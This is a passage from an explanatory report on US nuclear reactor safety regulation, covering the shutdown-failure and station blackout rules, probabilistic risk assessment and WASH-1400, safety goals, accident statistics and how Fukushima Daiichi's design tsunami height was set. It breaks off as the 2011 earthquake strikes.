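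The task force wrote that some of the problems involved multiple failures that exceeded the existing design basis. Its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) called the neglect of the "human element" the main deficiency and warned that further narrow requirements would only add to the "quiltwork" of regulation. Regulators could have learned some of this sooner from WASH-1400, which drew attention to small leaks in 1975, and from a 1977 event at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back emergency cooling before they found the leak. Walker and Wellock say that the NRC recognised only after the accident that nobody had been collecting and sharing such reports, and that it then set up an office to do so.

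### When the reactor does not shut down

Most of the accident analyses in Chapter 15 assume that the control rods enter the core when the protection system signals a shutdown. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a "scram", and the NRC calls its failure after an ordinary disturbance an "anticipated transient without scram".

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the current that held the control rods up passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. If each breaker fails once in a thousand attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. E. P. Epler, an engineer at Oak Ridge, warned the AEC's advisory committee in 1969 that a common cause could make redundant parts like these fail together. The AEC proposed changes in 1973. Manufacturers and utilities replied that a failed shutdown was too unlikely to justify the cost,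 and the argument went on for a decade. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods in Browns Ferry's third reactor failed to insert fully on the first attempt. Operators needed several more attempts to get them all in.

On 25 February 1983 the water in one of Salem Unit 1's steam generators fell too low, and the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. An operator pressed the manual switch about 25 seconds later, and the rods dropped. Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. The automatic signal worked through the same type of part in each breaker, and poor maintenance had left both parts liable to stick. The manual switch worked because it also used a separate coil. This combination of failures, which has a probability of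 one in a million under the simple calculation, had occurred twice in four days. The plant was at low power and suffered no damage.

The NRC issued section 50.62, its rule on transients without scram, in June 1984. It requires equipment that works differently from the normal shutdown system, so that the same fault is unlikely to disable both:

- Pressurised water reactors need a separate means of stopping the turbine and starting emergency feedwater automatically.
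- Pressurised water reactors from two manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, also need a second automatic way to release the control rods.
- Boiling water reactors need a second way to insert the rods, an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system that can inject enough boron, which absorbs neutrons, to stop the reaction.

The rule did not require a second shutdown system at Salem because the NRC judged that Westinghouse plants, including Salem, could better withstand the pressure rise. The NRC separately ordered improvements to the existing breakers.

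### The station blackout rule

The list included the simultaneous loss of the grid and one emergency generator, but not the failure of every generator, because several well-maintained machines were not expected to fail at once. The NRC's *Issue 145*, a later review of common-cause failure, lists station blackout and transients without scram among the related safety issues.

The blackout rule grew out of risk analysis and operating experience, not a core-melt accident. WASH-1400 had identified blackout as a significant contributor to risk, and operating records showed how often plants lost the grid and how often diesel generators failed to start. In 1980 an NRC appeal board treated blackout as a design-basis event for the St. Lucie plant in Florida, where the grid was unreliable. The NRC did not extend that decision to other plants. It studied the question for most of the decade and in June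 1988 issued section 50.63, which requires each plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover.

Engineers call this the coping time. It depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose the grid, and how long the grid usually takes to return. Most plants ended up with four or eight hours. The owner has to show that the batteries will last that long, that equipment will not overheat in rooms without ventilation, and that the plant has enough water. A large reactor needs around 200 tonnes for four hours, or more if the blackout starts immediately after shutdown. The owner may also install an extra power source. If tests show that it can be ready within ten minutes, the rule does not require a coping analysis.

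A coping time is based on an estimate of how soon power is likely to return. A four-hour analysis does not show what would happen if the outage lasted longer. The rule drew its estimates from experience of grid failures and repairs, which made sense for storms and equipment faults. It did not require owners to plan for an event that wrecked both the power lines and the plant's own electrical equipment.

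### The 1985 severe accident policy

These rules aimed to prevent particular sequences from melting the core. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also considered a general rule on severe accidents, meaning those that badly damage the core whatever their cause. The task force's final report had recommended looking at design features for melted cores, and in October 1980 the NRC asked for comments on such a rule.

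The Commission abandoned the idea in a policy statement of August 1985, which concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public and saw no basis for immediate general rules on severe accidents. Applicants with new designs would have to do more, including completing a risk assessment and showing that they had dealt with the lessons of Three Mile Island. For existing plants, the Commission promised a search for unusual weaknesses. In 1988 it asked every owner to carry one out, and the owners' studies led to hundreds of proposed improvements. The search departed from the fixed list because each owner had to look for the accident sequences most likely to damage its own plant.

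The instructions for dealing with a melting core remained voluntary. During the 1990s the industry wrote severe accident management guidelines, and all operating plants had adopted them by the end of 1998. Operators first follow emergency procedures to try to save the core. If that fails, they turn to the guidelines, and the priority becomes keeping the containment intact. The guidelines describe the trade-offs involved. Water cools hot fuel but can produce steam and hydrogen, and venting the containment lowers its pressure but releases radioactive gas.

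Because the guidelines were voluntary, NRC inspectors did not check them as they checked licence requirements. The policy relied on each owner to prepare for the final stage of an accident, when training could matter most. When inspectors did check in 2011, they found that every site had guidelines but many had not consistently updated them or practised using them.

### Lighter requirements for the added events

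The NRC did not simply add failed shutdowns and blackouts to the set of design-basis accidents. It wrote easier terms for them.

| | Large pipe break | Failed shutdown | Station blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further failures assumed | Loss of the grid and the worst single component failure | No additional single failure | No additional single failure or accident |
| Equipment that counts | Safety-related only | Ordinary equipment, if it is reliable and independent of the normal shutdown system | Ordinary equipment, if it is reliable enough |
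| Analysis | Deliberately cautious, or realistic with the uncertainty quantified | Realistic studies behind the rule; the owner mainly has to install the equipment | Realistic estimate of the plant's response |
| What the owner must show | The core stays within fixed limits | The required equipment is in place and works | The core stays cooled for the coping time |

There is a good argument for looser rules when analyzing and equipping a plant for a blackout. Adding another failure to a blackout would make a rare event even rarer, and the strictest quality requirements can make a simple pump or generator very expensive. A regulator who insisted on those requirements might get no extra equipment, and Browns Ferry had shown that ordinary pumps can save a core. The drawback is that a realistic estimate leaves less room for error than a cautious one, and the blackout analysis does not cover what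 happens if the steam-driven pump also fails.

The NRC says in its 2026 proposal that it first considered including blackouts and failed shutdowns in a new legal definition of design-basis events. It decided against this because experience had shown that it could deal with them adequately "without the same regulatory treatment". A separate category of beyond-design-basis events would let it address risks that do not justify relying only on safety-related equipment or cautious analysis. The existing rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns would stay, but the new definition would let applicants drop some other events that no specific rule covers if they judged them not credible. The proposal was still not final in late October 2026, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major reactor change completed under the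 same presidential order.

About a hundred American reactors have run for the 38 years since the blackout rule, and neither a blackout nor a failed shutdown has melted a core in any of them. Those roughly 3,800 reactor-years show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such accidents is below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year, though the true rate may be far lower. The operating record shows that plants can install and maintain the equipment for these accidents under lighter rules, but the claim that the remaining risk is small has to rest on analysis.

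### Learning after the event

Defenders of the system can point out that the NRC did more than fix the part that had failed. It required a fire analysis for every area of every plant after a candle set fire to one seal, and a different kind of equipment after two breakers stuck. It issued the blackout rule before any blackout had melted a core, and the rule added a test for existing plants that their original licences had not included. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) extended the same approach to equipment ordered after Fukushima.

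The timing of the rule is harder to defend, because engineers had described the danger of a failed shutdown 14 years before the failure at Salem, and the NRC did not issue its final rule until 16 months after it. In 1979 an NRC task force conceded that the agency's image as a "reactionary body" was partially deserved, and said that safety policy should not be a "stepchild of future events".

In June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all feedwater and its steam generators boiled dry. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, the relief valve opened three times and failed to close properly the third time. The same fault had helped to destroy Three Mile Island's reactor six years earlier. Davis-Besse's operators restored feedwater within minutes, and the core was unharmed. The changes in training may well have helped, but the plant had again suffered more failures than its design-basis analysis assumed. The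 NRC opened a separate issue on deficiencies in its rules for design-basis accidents and single failures.

Adding exceptions in this way works best when the first accident of a new kind is mild. Browns Ferry and Salem damaged no fuel, and at Three Mile Island the containment held. The NRC could take its time studying all three, with the evidence intact and almost no harm to the public. It could not ensure that the next kind of accident missing from the list would first occur in so mild a form.

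## Accident frequencies and what the estimates miss

Engineers now estimate the likelihood of accidents, as Farmer had proposed, using probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators with rates of human error to estimate an accident frequency for the whole plant. Analysts using it no longer have to decide in advance which safety systems could fail together, as was necessary for the fixed list, but they still have to think of what could make those systems fail.

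### How an assessment works

An assessment has four steps:

1. Analysts list the initiating events, such as a pipe break or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each one happens.
2. For each initiating event they draw an event tree. It branches at every system or human action that could stop the accident, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.
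3. They find the probability of failure at each branch by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failed system to the faults that could have caused it.
4. They multiply the figures along each path to get the frequency of that sequence, then add up all the sequences that end in a damaged core.

A hypothetical plant has two emergency generators, either of which can supply enough power. A generator may be unavailable because it is under repair (probability 0.01), because its starter fails (0.006) or because it gets no fuel (0.004). Any one of these disables the generator, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets 0.02. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators are unavailable, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004.

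Suppose the plant loses the grid 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. If both generators fail, the operators can still save the core by restoring power before the batteries run out, but one time in ten they are too late. The event tree then has three paths:

| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per million years | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 49,980 | Safe |
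| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 18 | Safe |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 2 | Damaged |

The estimate of 2 in a million per year assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose 5 percent of generator failures disable both machines, perhaps because a mechanic made the same mistake on each. Each generator's 0.02 probability of failure then consists of 0.001 for shared failures and 0.019 for separate ones. The probability of losing both becomes 0.001 + 0.019², or about 0.00136. These common-cause failures raise the estimated frequency of core damage to about 7 in a million per year, more than three times the original estimate.

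Now suppose a flood reaches the site once in 10,000 years and disables everything, including the batteries. The flood adds 100 in a million per year, for a total of 107, but an analyst who never thought of it would report 7.

The total for all initiating events is the plant's *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. A second stage of analysis examines whether the containment would hold after core damage, which gives the *large early release frequency*. NRC staff define a large early release as a significant release from the containment before people nearby can evacuate, so that radiation could harm them promptly. If the containment failed early in one of every ten core damage accidents, a core damage frequency of 7 in a million would mean a large early release frequency of 0.7 in a million. A third stage, done less often, estimates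 deaths and contamination outside the plant.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) gives typical core damage frequencies for water-cooled plants of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and typical large early release frequencies ten times lower. Estimates for new designs are lower, such as 2 in a million for the European Pressurised Reactor in Finland.

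### WASH-1400

Engineers had wanted estimates of accident frequency for more than twenty years before they could produce a usable one. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 memorandum in which the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, finding the probability of each link and combining them. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields well.

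In 1965 Research Planning Corporation, a Californian contractor, produced another estimate for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It put the probability of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophic accident. The AEC recognised that the contractor had no good way to estimate common-cause failures, and it did not publish the work.

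Fault trees, which engineers had used in developing the Minuteman missile, offered a more orderly method. The AEC also faced political pressure. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished 1965 work, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to lead it. He warned that there might be too little data for accurate results. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, thought they might have to learn by trying.

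More than 50 people worked on the study for three years, and the NRC published it as WASH-1400 in October 1975. They analysed two reactors and tried to use realistic failure and human error rates. They estimated the core-melt frequency at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, according to *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012). For a hundred reactors, that means one melted core every 200 years, or every 33 years at the upper bound.

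According to Bartel, the study's estimate of how often cores would melt was higher than experts had expected, though it also found that most melts would do less harm than many people feared. The large pipe break contributed less to the risk than people had thought, while small leaks, station blackouts, ordinary disturbances and human errors contributed more. The most severe accident on the list was therefore a poor guide to which accidents were most likely to melt a core.

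The summary at the front of the study caused most of the controversy. Its charts showed reactors as far less dangerous than hurricanes, air crashes and other hazards. Dixy Lee Ray, then chairman of the AEC, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The odds in poker are exact, but the estimates for reactors relied on little data and a great deal of judgement. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California.

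In its September 1978 report, the Lewis group strongly endorsed the method used in WASH-1400 and said it had made the study of reactor safety more rational, but found that WASH-1400 greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group also criticised its optimistic assumptions about evacuation, its focus on reactors running only at full power, and its treatment of earthquakes, human error and fires. The Browns Ferry fire had happened seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 was published.

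In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically, though it still said the study contained important insights. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Two months later came the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC had been right to distrust the totals, but the study's ranking had pointed to this kind of accident, and the Lewis group had said it received too little attention in the regulations.

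### The safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission urged the NRC to state more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the seven years of proposals, workshops and trial use that led to the policy of August 1986. The policy's first goal is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

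The Commission set two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

These objectives are hard to apply, because an analyst has to follow each accident all the way to the neighbours' deaths. The NRC therefore works with two limits that stop at the plant: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out how NRC staff connected them to the health objectives, using a detailed risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia:

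| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from everything else | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent of that | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance that the release chosen for the calculation kills a given neighbour | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Working limit after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 for a large early release | 1 in 10,000 for core damage |

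Each frequency in the fourth row is the value in the second row divided by the value in the third. The method is cautious because, for the core damage limit, the staff assumed that the containment always failed and that every accident was as bad as the one with the worst cancer consequences in the Surry assessment. That accident accounted for only 0.2 percent of Surry's calculated cancer risk. But the results come from one plant, and White points out that data from another plant would give different limits.

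The derivation also came after the limits were proposed. In 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for core melts. The following year the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, defended the same figure, arguing that an accident like Three Mile Island should not recur more than once in several decades. The Commission left the figure out of its 1986 policy, then in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". Staff proposed the limit of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases in 1997. The Surry calculation shows that the limits are consistent with the health objectives, but it does not explain why 1 in 10,000 was chosen.

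Neither the objectives nor the working limits cover land contamination, so a plant could satisfy both and still have an accident that forced people out of a region for years. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown how serious land contamination could be. In 2000 they advised against setting a numerical goal for it because their tools for predicting it were too weak. They suggested a general statement about the environment instead, but the Commission decided not to revise the policy.

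Other countries have set different numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey for the Nuclear Energy Agency, finds that 1 in 100,000 is a common benchmark for core damage, often for new plants, while many regulators accept 1 in 10,000 for old ones. The Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in a million for both new and old plants. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Some limits also differ in what they cover. France's limit of 1 in 100,000 for new plants includes natural hazards, but its stricter objective of 1 in a million covers only failures that start inside the plant.

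### An assessment is also a list

In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Hossein Nourbakhsh, an adviser to the NRC's safeguards committee, compares risk assessment with the fixed list of design-basis accidents. In a risk assessment, the analyst works through combinations of success and failure in all the plant's systems, including those that are not safety-related, rather than stopping at a single failure. The resulting list is much longer, and the event trees make it harder to overlook a combination.

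Analysts start from a list of initiating events, and any event they leave out adds nothing to the estimated accident frequency. Omissions can therefore only make the estimate too low, while errors in failure rates can make it too high or too low. Cautious assumptions elsewhere may make up for the omissions, but nobody can tell whether they do without knowing how much the missing events would add.

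In the invented plant, the analyst who left out the flood reported 7 in a million, well below the American working limit of 100 in a million. The true figure is 107, which is above the limit. More careful analysis of the generators would not have revealed this. Halving their failure probability would cut the reported figure from 7 to 3, but the true figure only from 107 to 103, still above the limit.

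An uncertainty range would not give much warning either. Analysts usually produce one by varying the model's inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump, and the flood is missing from every version of the model. Nourbakhsh calls this completeness uncertainty. It includes "unknown unknowns" and known contributors that nobody can yet model, such as how well the organisation running the plant performs. In 1987 the safeguards committee told the Commission that "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" was one cause of a fundamental inability to calculate risk precisely. In 1990 the Commission decided that the uncertainties were too large to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements.

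Looking back after forty years, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, judged WASH-1400 more favourably, saying that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This is strong evidence that careful people can list most of what may go wrong after an accident has begun, but weaker evidence that they can list what might start one. For example, a tsunami that floods a plant's generators causes a station blackout, which WASH-1400 included as an accident sequence. An analyst who included that sequence but considered only storms and mechanical faults as causes would still get its frequency wrong.

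Defenders also say that estimating the total accident frequency was never the main purpose of these assessments. According to Sornette and colleagues, specialists stopped regarding them as measures of the true risk many years ago, and use them to compare designs, find weak points and decide where to spend money. An incomplete assessment can be very useful for those purposes, since a weak valve is worth replacing even if the assessment left out floods. But the ranking of risks is misleading if a missing item belongs at the top. And once a regulator publishes a limit, people will compare the total with it, even if specialists didn't intend the total to be used that way.

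A fixed list has the same gaps and gives no indication of how much they matter. An assessment at least records which events it covers, so a reviewer can notice that floods are missing. The Lewis group did roughly this with earthquakes and fires, and the NRC responded by commissioning research on both.

### Predictions and the accident record

If assessments leave out a large share of the risk, reactors should have more accidents than the assessments predict. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted ten core melts worldwide in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation up to 2011, or one per 1,450 reactor-years. A 2008 industry estimate for American plants was one per 50,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 melts worldwide over the same period.

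The comparison is weaker evidence against the American estimate than it looks. Five of the ten melts happened before 1970, some in small or experimental reactors. Only three on the paper's list were in pressurised or boiling water reactors, the types that American utilities operate: Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, and Fukushima, which the paper counts once although three reactors melted. Three melts in 14,500 reactor-years is about one in 4,800. The true rate for these types is somewhat higher, because the 14,500 includes years of operation by other types. This rate is still at least ten times the American estimate, but it is based on only three events. The American estimate also describes plants where the lessons of Three Mile Island had already been applied.

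Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then tried four statistical models on the same ten events, with and without Fukushima.

| Model | Core-melt rate per reactor-year before Fukushima | After |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The rate never changes, and the estimate starts from an earlier risk assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| The rate falls steadily over time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
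| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

The paper favors the last model because reactors run for decades, so the state of the fleet in one year helps predict its state in the next. In that model, Fukushima raised the estimated risk more than fortyfold, though the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten. With some 430 operating reactors, a rate of 1 in 510 per reactor-year implies nearly one melted core a year, but none occurred in the decade after Fukushima. The model that assumes steady improvement gives a rate about sixty times lower from the same data. Ten events are too few to settle which model is right, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of model.

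Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticise a 2011 French newspaper article in which an engineer and an economist called a major accident in Europe within thirty years a certainty. The pair had divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years to get 1.2. This is an expected number of accidents, which corresponds to a probability of about 70 percent that at least one will occur. If the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident, because one tsunami caused them all, the probability falls to about 46 percent.

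Sornette and colleagues made a narrower comparison, counting three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the highest of the typical estimates, implies 1 to 1.5 expected accidents over that period. Three or more would then occur by chance 8 to 19 percent of the time, so the record is not very surprising. The estimates fit the record of large releases less well. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years implies 0.1 to 0.15 expected releases, but there were two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The probability of two or more is about 1 percent or less. However, Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and assessments of Western plants were not meant to describe it. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one release, and at least one would occur by chance 10 to 14 percent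 of the time.

Sornette and colleagues warn that small numbers of accidents cannot support broad conclusions, so they studied 99 incidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Costs followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, meaning that incidents ten times as costly were about one-fifth as frequent. The curve from WASH-1400 falls much faster, and they found that it understated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred. Incidents became roughly 70 percent less frequent after Chernobyl, but the proportion of very costly ones did not measurably change. They conclude that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from escalating.

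*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) extended the data to 174 events. The median cost of the larger events fell from $283 million to $77 million after Three Mile Island, but the most extreme events became costlier, and Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of all the damage since 1946. The paper estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), which used 216 events, estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years for the chance of such an accident to reach 50 percent, assuming a fleet of 388 reactors.

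The forecast, which the paper calls "dire", is equivalent to between 1 and 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, at or a little above the American working limit for a large early release. The comparison is inexact because the forecast concerns cost, while the limit concerns prompt danger to neighbours. Even so, the forecast suggests that the world's reactors have performed somewhat worse than the limit would allow, and perhaps ten times worse than many of the individual assessments. Much of the alarm comes from the size of the fleet, because an accident that is very rare at any one plant is much more likely to happen somewhere among nearly 400.

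### Pooling different reactors and eras

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of statistics altogether. They argue that there is no stable population of reactors from which to calculate an accident rate, because every reactor is different and each accident leads to changes at the remaining plants. Three Mile Island, for example, led to better simulators and emergency procedures.

Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty, because drivers and companies also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find regularities in the losses. The reply is fair for the smaller, more frequent events, whose rate the researchers could check over several decades. It is much less convincing for the largest events, since Chernobyl and Fukushima together make up 84 percent of the costs in the 2016 data. Those data also include uranium mills, reprocessing plants and waste stores,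 which a reactor's risk assessment does not cover, and the forecast does not account for improvements after Fukushima.

Specialists in risk assessment explain the gap differently. They told Wheatley and colleagues that the method is sound, but that analysts often apply it only to normal operation or to events that begin inside the plant. Critics then compare a partial estimate with a record that includes accidents from all causes. This explanation may well be correct, but accepting it means accepting most of the completeness objection, because a figure that leaves out floods and earthquakes does not estimate the total frequency of core melt.

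### Hazards from outside, and several reactors at once

The omitted causes may account for most of the risk. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* combines generic risk models with a large database of precursors, events that might have led to an accident but did not. It attributes 95 percent of the risk to exogenous factors, which arise outside the system being analysed. It also estimates that new designs built around these factors could reduce the frequency of Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years. Precursors provide more data because they are far more common than accidents, but the results still depend on the models that convert each precursor into a probability of disaster.

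Core damage frequency also doesn't show whether an external hazard would damage several reactors at once, because it is measured per reactor per year. Sornette and colleagues note that the traditional method treats each reactor as if it stood alone in an ideal environment. Suppose six reactors share a site and each has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. If they fail independently, one melts about every 1,700 years on average, and the staff of the other five can help. If every melt is caused by a flood that hits the whole site, all six melt together once every 10,000 years on average, with roads cut and the staff divided among them.

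Traditional assessments left out the pools where plants store used fuel. These pools also need cooling, and an earthquake or flood can threaten them along with the cores. The Czech Republic now adds damage in the pools to its total when it judges changes to a plant, and Switzerland has a separate objective for fuel damage.

In 2026, fifteen years after three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Gordon and colleagues still listed the combined risk of several reactors and fuel pools at one site among the emerging challenges. Practice varies even among countries with numerical goals for deaths outside the plant. South Korea calculates the risk for each reactor separately, while Britain applies its targets for individual and societal risk of death to the whole site.

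## How flood and earthquake levels are set, and how Fukushima's was exceeded

Engineers designing a nuclear plant have to decide how high floodwater could rise and how hard the ground could shake. Regulators have two main ways to set these design-basis levels. They can take the worst event on record and add a margin, or choose a frequency, such as once in 10,000 years, and require the plant to withstand the flood or earthquake that analysts expect that often.

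### Records and frequencies

The American rule, General Design Criterion 2, requires important equipment to keep performing its safety functions through earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods and tsunamis, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). Designers start with the most severe events reported for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records are short, incomplete and not very accurate.

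The criterion doesn't specify how large the margin must be. According to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, engineers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly took the largest earthquake recorded in a region, made it somewhat stronger, and assumed it would strike at the point nearest the plant. They didn't have to state how often such an earthquake would happen. Researchers who calculated this in the 1990s found that the earthquakes used in existing designs recurred on average every 1,000 to 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. The expected frequency of a stronger earthquake could therefore differ a hundredfold between two plants whose design earthquakes had both been properly approved.

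To set a flood level by frequency, analysts draw a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that the water will rise above each height. The regulator picks an acceptable chance and reads the height off the curve. If the regulator picks 1 in 10,000, a plant has about a 0.4 percent chance of a flood above its design level during a 40-year life (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰). For 60 such sites, with a combined 2,400 years of exposure, the chance that at least one will have such a flood is about 21 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰).

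This calculation assumes that the sites are independent, but one earthquake can send a tsunami to all the plants on the same coast. As with several reactors on one site, this dependence makes it less likely that at least one plant will have an accident, but more likely that several will have one on the same day.

Written records rarely go back far enough to support a figure like once in 10,000 years. A 400-year record has only about a 4 percent chance of containing an event that rare. Analysts must supplement the records with geological evidence or with events on similar coasts elsewhere. An engineer who starts from the worst recorded event is also limited by the short record, and has only the safety margin to allow for anything worse.

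### The design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained permits for the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, between 1966 and 1972. Its designers used historical records, as engineers elsewhere did, but they did not add the usual margin. They chose the tsunami that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile, which at magnitude 9.5 is the largest on record. The tide at Onahama, a port about 50 kilometres south of the site, had reached 3.122 metres that day, and this became the plant's design-basis tsunami height. (Heights at Fukushima are measured from a reference level at Onahama, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.)

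The site was originally a bluff 30 to 35 metres high. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, mainly, in the IAEA's view, because pumping up seawater for cooling costs less at a lower site. Digging also put the heavy buildings on firm ground. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres. A design tsunami of 3.1 metres would leave even the pumps dry, and the main buildings seemed to have a margin of almost 7 metres.

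Much of this reassurance came from a gap in the records. The Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, runs along the whole coast. Historians knew of large earthquakes on other parts of it, and of tsunamis up to 38 metres high further north, but of none from the part opposite the plant. The designers concluded from this that a large earthquake would not happen there. They counted the Chilean earthquake as a source of waves from across the Pacific, but did not think a similar one could occur off Fukushima.

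The IAEA argues that they could have supposed that, since Chile, Alaska (magnitude 9.2 in 1964) and Japan all lie on the same belt of colliding plates around the Pacific. This criticism relies partly on hindsight. The agency's guide on the subject came out in 1979, seven years after the last permit, and even in 2011 most Japanese seismologists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible in the Japan Trench.

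TEPCO revised its estimate twice by a standard method:

| Year | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide level at Onahama in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Computer simulation of earthquakes, mostly near Japan |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The same method, with newer data on the seabed and tides |
| 11 March 2011 | 13.1 m, and up to 15.5 m on the site | The actual tsunami |

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers published the method in 2002. An analyst starts with a set of standard earthquake sources, varies the position, depth and angle of each fault, and keeps the highest wave that results. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, and the highest wave was 5.7 metres. The set of sources included no earthquake in the trench opposite the plant, so more simulations of the same kind would not have revealed the danger.

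After these estimates, TEPCO raised the motors of the seawater pumps, which a tsunami of the estimated height would have submerged. The regulator had not asked for the new calculations and never formally reviewed them, so the plant's licensed tsunami height was still 3.1 metres when the accident happened. Trial calculations from 2008 that did include an earthquake opposite the plant gave heights of up to 15.7 metres, and TEPCO was still having them studied at the time of the accident.

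TEPCO had also tried the frequency approach. A trial calculation in 2006 put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at the site between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, though the company did not treat this as the real frequency. At that rate, the chance of such a wave within the next five years was at most 1 in 20,000. The 2011 tsunami does not strictly disprove the estimate, but it makes it very hard to believe. A hazard curve depends on assumptions about where large earthquakes can happen just as much as a single design wave does.

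### The accident

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running at full power, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for maintenance. The three running reactors shut down automatically when sensors detected the shaking, and then produced only decay heat.

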